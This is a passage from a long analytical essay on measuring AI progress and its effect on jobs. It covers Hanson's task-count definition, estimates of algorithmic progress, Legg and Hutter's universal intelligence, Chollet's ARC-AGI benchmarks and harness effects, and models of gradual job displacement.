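Suppose researchers start with ten tasks and solve one a year. After nine years one task remains, and AI in Rich's sense is still completely unsolved. Hanson's tally would be nine out of ten, but it would not count any improvement on those nine tasks after machines had learned them.

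AI researchers have also excluded work because of its method. When Hanson presented a paper on probability at the main international AI conference in 1991, someone asked him, "How can this be AI, since it uses math?" Probability specialists had set up their own conference to have somewhere to publish. Two decades later, Hanson found that AI researchers readily accepted math and theory. Someone measuring the field's progress in 1991 could have left out some of the work that later became central to it.

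### Whether uncounted gains matter for jobs

Defenders of the task definition can accept all of these measurements and reply that they were asking who holds which job. Nobody lost a role when the factoring record rose to 222 digits. A clerk who lost her job in 1970 because a computer took over her calculations was unaffected when the software later became a thousand times faster. This is a good reply to most of the evidence from solvers, but defenders who make it give up the claim that the tally measures machine intelligence.

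It works less well where a calculation is only slightly too slow or expensive, as it was for the delivery firm that kept its dispatcher only because of the cost of computing. Koch and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a problem is unsolvable for years, becomes solvable, almost always because of better algorithms, and then takes steadily less time to solve. Consider a planner who pieces schedules together because no solver can finish one by morning. Her job is safe, and the tally shows no change, while the solving time falls from a year to a month to two days, but she may lose part of her job once it drops below one night.

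### General models and the human yardstick

The objection was strongest when each program did one kind of task. A better integer-programming solver can solve more integer programs, but it cannot draft a letter. If a better training method reduces the computation a language model needs, the developer can use the spare computation to train a more capable model, which may then draft letters, write code and answer customers. A gain in training methods can therefore add to the count of automated human tasks.

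Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make it possible to estimate how large this effect is. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, then modelled capability as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the training method. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6, each year.

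Ho and colleagues also found that higher-scoring models on this scale can complete longer tasks, measured by how long they take a person. They estimate that a rise of 0.3 units corresponds to tasks about three times as long. Each year, then, better training methods would have tripled the length of the human tasks that models could do, even with no increase in computation. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units gives a factor between 1.4 and 6. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the factor for paid work could be quite different, but the gain clearly shows up when measured by human tasks.

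Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress with any precision. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates it while holding the amount of data and the model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* starts from the price of running openly available models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the least training computation any model has needed to reach a given score falls. The last column below shows the total saving if each rate held for three years.

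| Estimate | Saving per year | Time to halve the computation | Saving over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 18 months | 4× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 7½ months | 27× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4½ months | 216× |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 216,000× |

Part of this spread comes from definitions. A developer can train a small model with little compute by using the output of a large one, a method called distillation. A catch-up measure then counts the compute saved on the small model but leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues dropped such models from their calculation. A commenter replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on LessWrong considers 60 too high and 3 too low.

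The uncertainty within a single study can be nearly as large. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 around a central estimate of 6, mostly because the three Llama families imply different values of *k*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but the similarity is weak evidence because one concerns training, another concerns the cost of running a model, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

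A deeper problem is that the same method can save different amounts of computation at different scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. These innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest standard of prediction and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computation available in 2023, they could account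 for a factor of 3,360, mostly from the switch to transformers.

If this is right, the transformer improved results much more on the computers of 2023 than it would have on those of 2012, so one can't neatly separate gains in algorithms from gains in hardware. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Hanson's blog, suggests that the two are also linked because researchers may always have plenty of good ideas for algorithms but be unable to try most of them until computers are fast enough.

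Developers now apply both kinds of gain to the same models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 estimate that algorithms have become two to six times more efficient a year. Together, these rates increase effective training computation 10- to 30-fold a year. As long as developers use that increase to build models that do more of people's work, the tally will count much of it, so the objection is weaker than when Grace collected her figures. It still holds when a developer uses the gains to sell the same model at a tenth of the price, or to improve a model at something it already does better than any person.

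## Measuring machine intelligence without a list of human tasks

A critic who thinks a count of human tasks misses most of the progress in computing needs another measure. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one that doesn't refer to people. Chollet's measure, from 2019, keeps people as the standard of comparison but leaves out their jobs.

### Universal intelligence

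In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts. They summarized these as the idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments, then defined each part of that idea mathematically.

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, whether a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. The environment is everything the agent deals with. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, an agent can do no better than guess one head every time and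 win half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the agent can learn it from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

Which agent earns the higher total reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to collect 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then collects 1.0 per turn. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. One could give later rewards less weight, but whatever fixed discount rate one chose, some tasks would need a longer view. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so each environment's rewards determine how much speed matters.

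An agent *π* then has an expected total reward *V* between 0 and 1 in each environment *μ*. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

where *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, chance events included, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight.

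Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

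A toy case with two agents and three environments shows how the sum works. One agent, the learner, keeps statistics on which actions have worked well recently. The other, the chess machine, plays perfect chess and does nothing else. The numbers are invented, and a real program for chess would be much longer than 10 bits.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess machine's reward |
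|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the same button every turn | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Win at chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8, or 0.325. The chess machine scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A tally of human tasks would rank the chess machine higher, because it would include chess but not alternating between two buttons, which nobody does for a living. Legg and Hutter also expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score very low, because it is so specialized. They note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

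Universal intelligence has no human ceiling, so a chess program that keeps improving after it has passed the best players keeps scoring higher, if only slightly. But computing the same moves with less hardware doesn't raise the score. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of the measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate goal for the field. So the objection that the tally ignores faster solvers also applies to universal intelligence, unless the extra speed leads to better choices.

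### Trouble with the formula

No method can calculate *K* in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. A search can therefore lower the estimate of *K*, but it usually can't confirm that the estimate equals *K*.

Legg and Hutter accept this because they think a definition and a test serve different purposes. They compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests of it.

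Legg and Hutter sketch two such tests. A tester could generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and weight the agent's results by the length of the programs. Or the tester could start with the shortest programs, which contribute most to the sum, and work upwards, resetting the agent's memory so that it can't learn the order. Both tests use the length of the program actually used in place of *K*. They left building a working test as a separate project.

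A more awkward problem is that a program's length depends on the language it's written in, or in their terms on the "reference machine". Suppose another reference machine has chess as a built-in instruction. Chess now needs only 1 bit, while the two button games need 6 and 7. The learner's score drops to 0.9/64 + 0.8/128, or about 0.02, and the chess machine's rises to 0.5, so their ranking changes even though the agents are the same.

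Switching reference machines changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, which would exclude one with chess built in, and they expect the choice to matter little for highly capable agents. They also admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike published a paper on how far the ranking depends on the chosen machine.

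Even with the right reference machine, most of the environments in the sum would matter to nobody. A program that simulated a dispatcher's work, including the streets, drivers and customers, would surely need more than 1,000 bits. Its weight would then be less than 10^-301, so dispatching perfectly would add essentially nothing to the score, almost all of which would come from tiny games.

Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent with a very high score must be good at learning in general, and so could probably learn dispatching too. That is plausible near the top of the scale but much less clear lower down. They also wonder whether people would score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. If a modest learning program outscored a person but could do none of her work, most people would conclude that the scale was a poor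 measure of intelligence.

### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, criticizes the task definition more directly. He quotes AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1968 version, which defines AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Chollet thinks this definition led researchers to build systems that did many of those tasks without being intelligent.

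His argument rests on how people and programs acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a program, because its makers can give it as much skill as they like by writing their own knowledge into it or training it on practically unlimited data. Two programs might play a new game equally well, one after a hundred rounds of practice and the other after ten million. A test of skill would give both the same score, along with a third program whose author had worked out the winning strategy and typed it in.

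Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. His formal definition also accounts for the range of tasks and how much each differs from what the system has already encountered.

Chollet's account makes the AI effect look more reasonable. When a program first played good checkers, critics said it wasn't really thinking, and AI researchers complained that the critics had changed the standard. In Chollet's view, the intelligence was in the researchers who worked out how to make the program, and the program was a product of that intelligence.

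He calls tests of skill perfectly appropriate when all anyone wants from the system is the task done as specified. An employer who needs invoices filed, for example, has no reason to care whether the software's skill came from learning or from a programmer. The tests become inadequate when the work changes in ways the system's makers didn't plan for, as it eventually does in most jobs.

### Why Chollet keeps people as the standard

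Chollet keeps the comparison with people that Legg and Hutter dropped, and calls a human frame of reference "necessary". An ability can be general only over some range of problems, and people can currently set and mark only problems that make sense to them. A fair comparison also requires both sides to start with similar knowledge. People come to a puzzle already expecting the world to contain separate, countable objects, and a program that lacks this prior knowledge would be solving a harder problem.

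Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, with this in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet listed the knowledge a solver needs and tried to keep it as close as possible to what people have from birth.

Tests based on human jobs, such as GDPval, take their list of tasks from people and let a machine use any amount of specialist knowledge. ARC uses puzzles that have no value to employers, and it relies on people to set the starting knowledge and to show how well a person can do with it.

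Legg and Hutter describe their measure as in no way centred on humans, but somebody still has to choose the reference machine. Chollet makes the equivalent choice openly by using a human standard, and his measure is more useful for comparing machines with people. It is less useful once machines have surpassed people, because a human standard can't show by how much.

A model can also do well on ARC through specialised design and training rather than a general ability to learn. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small model that the company's researchers built around the two-dimensional structure of the grids and trained from scratch on ARC data. After little more than four hours on a single graphics processor, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of the benchmark, about as many as some much larger general models. A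 single model of this kind scored only about 17% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. If the first score had measured a general ability to learn, the second would probably have been higher.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces static puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released this version in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the time that people solved all 135 games with no preparation, while the best-scoring AI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

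People and machines were not quite on the same scale, though. The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level that an AI system completes, it earns

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels carry more weight. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as that player earns 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. So a score of 60% doesn't mean that the system solved 60% of the levels. It could have solved every level with about 29% more actions than the baseline player, or played as well as she did on three-fifths of the weighted levels and failed the rest.

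Scores on ARC-AGI-3 barely moved at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

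The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort in both:

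| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort lowered the cost because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none.

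### Separating a model from its tools

The harness does not fully explain the 99.9% score, though TNW's title attributes the result to it. OpenAI had already run its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a harness with the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed context. That model scored 38.3%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI produced the 38.3% figure itself. The Decoder compares it with the official 7.8%, which would make the gain nearly fivefold, but OpenAI titled its own account *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two figures may well come from different sets of games. The comparison is cleaner within the Standard harness, where Astra's 62.7% is about eight times Sol's score. TNW says the benchmark supports this comparison.

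Which harness is fairer depends on who is being compared. Running every model through the same minimal software is a sensible way to rank models against each other, but a strange way to compare them with people. The human players remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and nobody counted that as outside help. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her own notes would also do badly at an unfamiliar game. The adapter's result therefore seems better for comparing models with people.

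With other harnesses, the skill comes from the engineers rather than the model. Researchers working with Duke University gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness, and it scored 97.1% on a game they knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one. They had built the harness for the first game, and the model had learned nothing it could use elsewhere. TNW also mentions a harness built by the chip company Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. That result is good evidence about Opus 5 if the harness only helped the model remember, but not if Nvidia's engineers wrote knowledge of the games into it.

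Chollet's rule for which harnesses to allow is about right. He excludes those made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. The adapter qualifies, since TNW confirms that it relies on documented features open to any developer. But a model always needs some harness to play, so "the model's own score" always means its score with particular software. The best ARC Prize can do is publish both results, as it has said it will.

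Neither score accounts for training before the test. The formula counts actions during the game, but not the computation used to choose them. A developer could train a model on a vast number of similar games and raise its score on new ones without necessarily improving its skill-acquisition efficiency in Chollet's full sense, which takes prior experience into account. Keeping the test games private reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

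ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, using its own shorthand to keep track of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for such symbolic models for years, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said the key question is how robust the ability is. He expected the system to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

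Astra's results also show the limit of a human standard. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but the score for each level is capped at 1, so it got no extra credit for beating the baseline player. A successor that needed half as many actions would get almost the same score.

### Recent definitions for people and machines

ARC Prize now defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to "acquire *any* skill a human can, as *efficiently* as a human can". This definition puts people and machines on one scale without a list of jobs. Under a strict reading, however, no individual person would qualify, because nobody can learn both surgery and the violin as efficiently as the people with the most talent for each. The definition effectively compares a single system with humanity as a whole, which is a very high standard. ARC Prize doesn't think Astra has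 met this standard, and TNW quotes the foundation as "not claiming that it is AGI".

Measuring how efficiently something learns also requires a unit. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which suits a game. For a trainee call-centre operator, the natural unit might be days of feedback or the number of customers she leaves dissatisfied while learning. A machine could easily learn more efficiently than a person by one of these measures and less efficiently by another.

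Ng's 2025 definition avoids this difficulty because it requires only reliably right answers to one kind of problem. The same rule applies to a person, a language model and a timetable solver. Ng doesn't have to weight one kind of problem against another, so he needs no equivalent of a reference machine, but his definition therefore gives no overall score. It also gives full credit for skill that comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. An enormous table of stored answers would count as intelligent about every question in it. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle long ago made this objection to the Turing test.

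ARC Prize's definition is closer to what people usually mean when they call somebody intelligent. Ng's is easier to apply, and for much paid work it would be just as useful to an employer. Neither would reflect the improvement if a program got the same answers with a thousandth of the computation, unless somebody measured efficiency by computation. The gains that critics say the task definition ignores are mostly in cost and speed, which can be measured without a definition of intelligence.

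How quickly a system learns still matters for jobs, and a tally of tasks doesn't measure it. Suppose two systems can each do a fifth of the work in an office, and one of them can pick up a new task from a day of corrections. Their pay-weighted task shares are the same, but the staff have much more to fear from the quick learner. It is less clear that ARC-AGI-3 can identify such a system. TNW reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra gained around 80 points on long-running knowledge work, on an Elo scale like the one used in chess, but lost about as many on a separate benchmark of economically weighted tasks. So far, a huge improvement at learning strange games has not brought a consistent improvement at paid work.

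## The argument that slow AI progress keeps people in their roles

Workers have less to fear from a model that improves only at strange games than from software that takes over their paid work while AI hardly advances by researchers' measures. The second case seems possible if a count of human tasks misses most gains in algorithms and hardware, because those gains could then displace workers without showing up in the count.

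Under the task definition, one could reply that software can't take people's jobs without AI progress, because software taking over people's work counts as AI.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software that takes over a human niche does something that previously only people could do.
2. By the task definition such software is AI, and unless it is a brain emulation it is conventional AI.
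3. Conventional AI advances slowly.
4. Therefore, until emulations arrive, people lose their niches to software slowly.

Hanson's 2016 essay contains most of the argument, including the definition of AI and the estimate that conventional AI needs two to four centuries. But his forecast about jobs doesn't depend on that definition. He expects machines to keep displacing people at a mild, fairly constant rate because jobs vary enormously in the computing power they need.

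Hanson also does not expect slow change to last forever. His argument excludes emulations, which he thinks would displace almost everyone over a short period, so slow AI progress would at best protect people's roles until emulation works. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects the world economy to enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months. In a comment on Econlib (2011), he predicted "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century.

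The first premise is false when people hold a niche only because they are cheaper than software. If the delivery firm keeps its dispatcher only because computing costs too much, a fall in price could let software take over her niche without doing anything that only people could do before.

Software can also put people out of work without taking over anyone's whole role. Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?* (2019) points out that the usual division of work into jobs suits human workers, and predicts that automation will take certain tasks first and leave people the rest. Suppose ten clerks each spend 70% of their time filing and 30% answering queries. Once software does the filing, three clerks can answer all the queries, so the firm can let the other seven go even though the software can't answer queries itself.

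Hanson also allows for larger changes. Machines might fill people's social roles, but if their costs and abilities differ enough from people's, other arrangements may be more efficient. A role could then disappear without a machine ever filling it.

Dividing software into emulations and conventional AI may also leave out other kinds. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson contrasts the software in human brains with the kinds "that we write (or train)". He says that emulation is one way to move brain software onto computers and that people may develop others. In his 2017 poll about the distant future, his Twitter followers mostly expected whole new categories of software to appear. The slow progress of familiar software would be poor evidence about all of these, even if they were called conventional AI.

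### What has to be slow

A bigger problem is the step from slow AI progress to slow job losses, because "AI progress" can mean two things.

AI progress could mean the rate at which software takes over human niches. In that case, saying that conventional AI advances slowly is the same as saying that people lose their niches to it slowly. The argument is valid, but it predicts nothing, because the definition puts no limit on how fast people could lose their jobs. If half of all office workers lost their jobs to software next year, a defender could say that AI had advanced quickly and keep the same definition. The definition does rule out saying that AI progress stood still while software took everyone's job.

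Alternatively, AI progress could mean rising ability in research fields, which is what Hanson asked researchers about. The argument is then substantive, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that over twenty years, ability in every field rises by only 5% of the distance to human level, while the price of running existing software falls a thousandfold. Firms then replace dispatchers, invoice clerks and proofreaders with software that could already match their work but wasn't cheaper. People lose their roles quickly, even though the software is all conventional AI and its ability has risen slowly.

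A defender might answer that replacing all those people is itself rapid AI progress. But that answer goes back to measuring progress by counting lost niches. The researchers estimated ability, so their estimates can no longer show that AI progress is slow.

The argument therefore needs a further premise, that people lose roles only as machine ability rises. Even that is too weak unless it also says how many roles they lose for each gain in ability. Let *R* be the share of niches that people have lost to software, *A* the ability of machines as a fraction of the distance to human level, and *c* the price of using them. If *R* depends only on *A* and *c*, then

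$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial A}\frac{dA}{dt} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial c}\frac{dc}{dt}$$

Slow progress in research makes *dA/dt* small. But people lose niches slowly only if falling prices also have little effect and no small gain in ability takes away a large share of their niches. Suppose machines start with no ability and gain 5% of human-level ability every twenty years, and every employer waits until they reach 95%. People would lose no niches for 380 years and might then lose all of them in the next twenty, even though ability rose at the same slow pace throughout.

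Job losses can also lag behind AI's abilities. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* distinguishes inventing a method from developing a product, getting firms to adopt it, and changing organisations and laws to support its use. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson mentions a survey in which people expected it to take about twice as long for most workers to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. He took this as a sign that such forecasts are unreliable, since he thought computers that could do everything more cheaply would do it. But the answers could be consistent if respondents expected firms and laws to take decades to adjust.

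### Hanson's reasons for expecting gradual change

Hanson argues separately that people will lose their niches gradually. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he starts with past competition between technologies. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel, and air conditioning cools the vast majority of buildings in rich, hot places. Yet people still walk, wear cotton, build with wood and buy paper books. He argues that an old technology lasts when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies across uses.

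Suppose a machine is twice as productive as a person on a typical task, but ten times as productive on some tasks and a tenth as productive on others. It will leave people plenty to do. A machine that is about twice as productive at everything will leave them very little, if it costs the same.

Mental work covers an enormous range of settings, and both people and computer systems vary widely. Hanson therefore expects that people could keep doing part of this work long after computers do most of it. He compares this with physical work, which machines have been taking over for a long time. People still do many important physical tasks by hand, and no single general machine ever took over all physical work at once.

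He then concedes that faster hardware might "overwhelm software variety". The hardware of human brains hardly improves, while computer hardware has improved rapidly for every kind of task. If hardware became 20 times faster and productivity rose in proportion, the machine that was a tenth as productive as a person on its worst tasks would become twice as productive as a person on them. Computing power that grows tenfold every five years would grow 20-fold in six and a half years.

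Hanson answers this worry with brain emulations, or ems. Ems run on computers, so they benefit from the same hardware as the software they compete with, and the variety of mental work should then let them keep many jobs for a long time. This is a sensible argument about ems, but it gives little reason to think people will keep their jobs, because human brains get no faster. His best case for gradual change applies mainly to a period after people have lost their jobs.

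Change could also be sudden if one research team made a discovery that let it build a system better than people at nearly all mental work. Hanson thinks this is possible but "pretty crazy", because it would require a far larger single advance than computer science has seen in a long while. In the AI Impacts interview, he describes innovation as many little improvements and a few bigger ones. The performance of the best locomotives since about 1800, for example, has jumped at times, but the biggest jumps account for a small fraction of the total gain. He admits that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a jump, but says it was in line with seventy years of progress in computing.

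Human-level AI is more likely to arrive early if progress comes in a few large steps than in many small ones. Suppose it is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year and about 10% over the next twenty years. If it instead takes 100 discoveries, one after another, with an average wait of two years for each, the average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only 20 years and the chance of finishing within the next twenty is practically zero.

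This calculation assumes that discoveries keep coming at the same average rate. Scott Alexander, reviewing *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, expected research to speed up as the economy grew and more money went into AI.

Hanson's evidence about the size of the steps also has a weakness. He measures step size partly by citations, and reports that these are distributed in much the same way in every academic field, with a few papers getting many and most getting few. If so, citations can't show whether AI has larger breakthroughs than other fields. They may mostly reflect how academics share out credit. The evidence from locomotives is better because it records what machines could do.

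### A model of computing needs

People often told Hanson that because computers improve exponentially, their effect on society must also be exponential, so the first visible job losses would warn of far larger losses to come. He gives his most precise argument against this in Overcoming Bias' *Lognormal Jobs*. He supposes that each kind of job requires a certain level of computing power before a computer can replace the people who do it. If these levels differ enough, even exponential growth in computing will displace people at a steady rate.

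The simplest version spreads the jobs evenly over powers of ten. In a post quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, Hanson describes machines' required ability as lying "somewhat evenly over many orders of magnitude". If the jobs extend over *W* powers of ten and computing takes *d* years to grow tenfold, the time from the first job lost to the last is

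$$T = W \times d$$

Hanson gives no numbers, but hypothetical ones show how much the spread matters. If computing power grows tenfold every five years and the jobs are spread evenly over 30 powers of ten in the computing power they require, displacement takes 150 years. Each tenfold gain displaces one-thirtieth of the jobs, although the last gain adds vastly more computing power than the first. If all the jobs lie within three powers of ten, displacement takes 15 years once it starts, and nobody loses a job to computers before then, however fast computing has grown.

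Even if old jobs disappear at a steady rate, the disruption to the people doing them is less steady. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, Hanson (2015) expects people who lose their jobs to move to work that machines can't yet do, as they have for centuries. But as machines advance, fewer of the old kinds of job remain. The table shows the 150-year case, assuming that workers spread evenly across the remaining jobs and that no new kinds of job appear.

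| Years since the start | Old jobs that computers have taken | Workers who lose their job that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 75 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 120 | 80% | 3.3% |
| 135 | 90% | 6.7% |
| 145 | 97% | 20% |

Computers take the same share of the old jobs every year, but a worker near the end of the process can expect to change jobs every few years. A comment under Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias claims that the percentage of workers who lose their jobs each year should stay "pretty constant" in the middle of the process, because people move to the jobs that remain. In this version, that percentage triples as computers go from having taken a quarter of the old jobs to three-quarters. It could stay constant if new kinds of work kept appearing that needed more computing than machines could yet supply.

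People who keep a role may still earn less from it. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents an early growth model in which computers first take the few jobs where their advantage over people is strongest. Wages rise at first because computers make the remaining human work more productive, but can fall later as computers take over most jobs.

Hanson's title refers to a lognormal distribution, in which the powers of ten follow a bell curve instead of an even spread. Suppose the bell curve has a standard deviation of 7.5 powers of ten, so that about 95% of jobs lie within a range of 30. At the same rate of computing growth, computers take about 1.1% of the original jobs a year at the middle of the curve and at least 0.65% a year for the 75 years around it, which is fairly steady. Early in the curve, however, the rate more than quadruples during the 37 years in which the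 share of jobs taken rises from 2% to 16%. So even if jobs extend over a very wide range, a slow start doesn't guarantee that displacement will stay slow.

The growth rate matters as much as the spread. In his review of Ford, Hanson noted that hardware gains had been slowing. If computing took ten years to grow tenfold, the 150 years would become 300. Better algorithms would shorten the time by reducing the computing power a job requires. At tenfold growth a year, the low end of the International AI Safety Report 2026's range for effective training computation, machines would cross 30 powers of ten in 30 years. That rate is probably too fast for this model, because it partly reflects spending on training, which can't keep rising indefinitely, and because the model concerns the computing needed to do a job, not to train a system. Still, a wide spread of jobs doesn't guarantee slow displacement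 if software improves quickly enough.

### If many jobs lie close together

Ford argued that job losses would be sudden, assuming that many jobs need roughly the same computing power. Hanson replied that the price of computing had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had "held pretty steady". He inferred that jobs are spread fairly evenly over a wide range of computing requirements, and he saw no particular reason to expect that a large number of them need only slightly more computing power than is now available.

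A commenter on *Lognormal Jobs* gave a reason to expect a flurry of automation lasting about a decade. Perception and control of the body take up a large part of the human brain, perhaps more than 5%. Evolution favoured smaller brains that use less energy, so a machine probably can't do this work with vastly less computing than the brain uses. If most jobs that people still hold use at least 5% of a brain, the computing they require varies by at most a factor of 20. Machines would cross that range in six and a half years if computing grew tenfold every five years. If the minimum is 1%, the range is a factor of 100 and would take ten years to cross.

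One commenter replied that jobs vary widely in what they require. Work that needs more than a human brain doesn't get done, and some work needs much less. The commenter also acknowledged that machines may do many jobs with far less hardware than people use, because evolution never selected people for doing office work with as few brain cells as possible. For example, long multiplication takes a person's full attention, but a pocket calculator does it with very little hardware.

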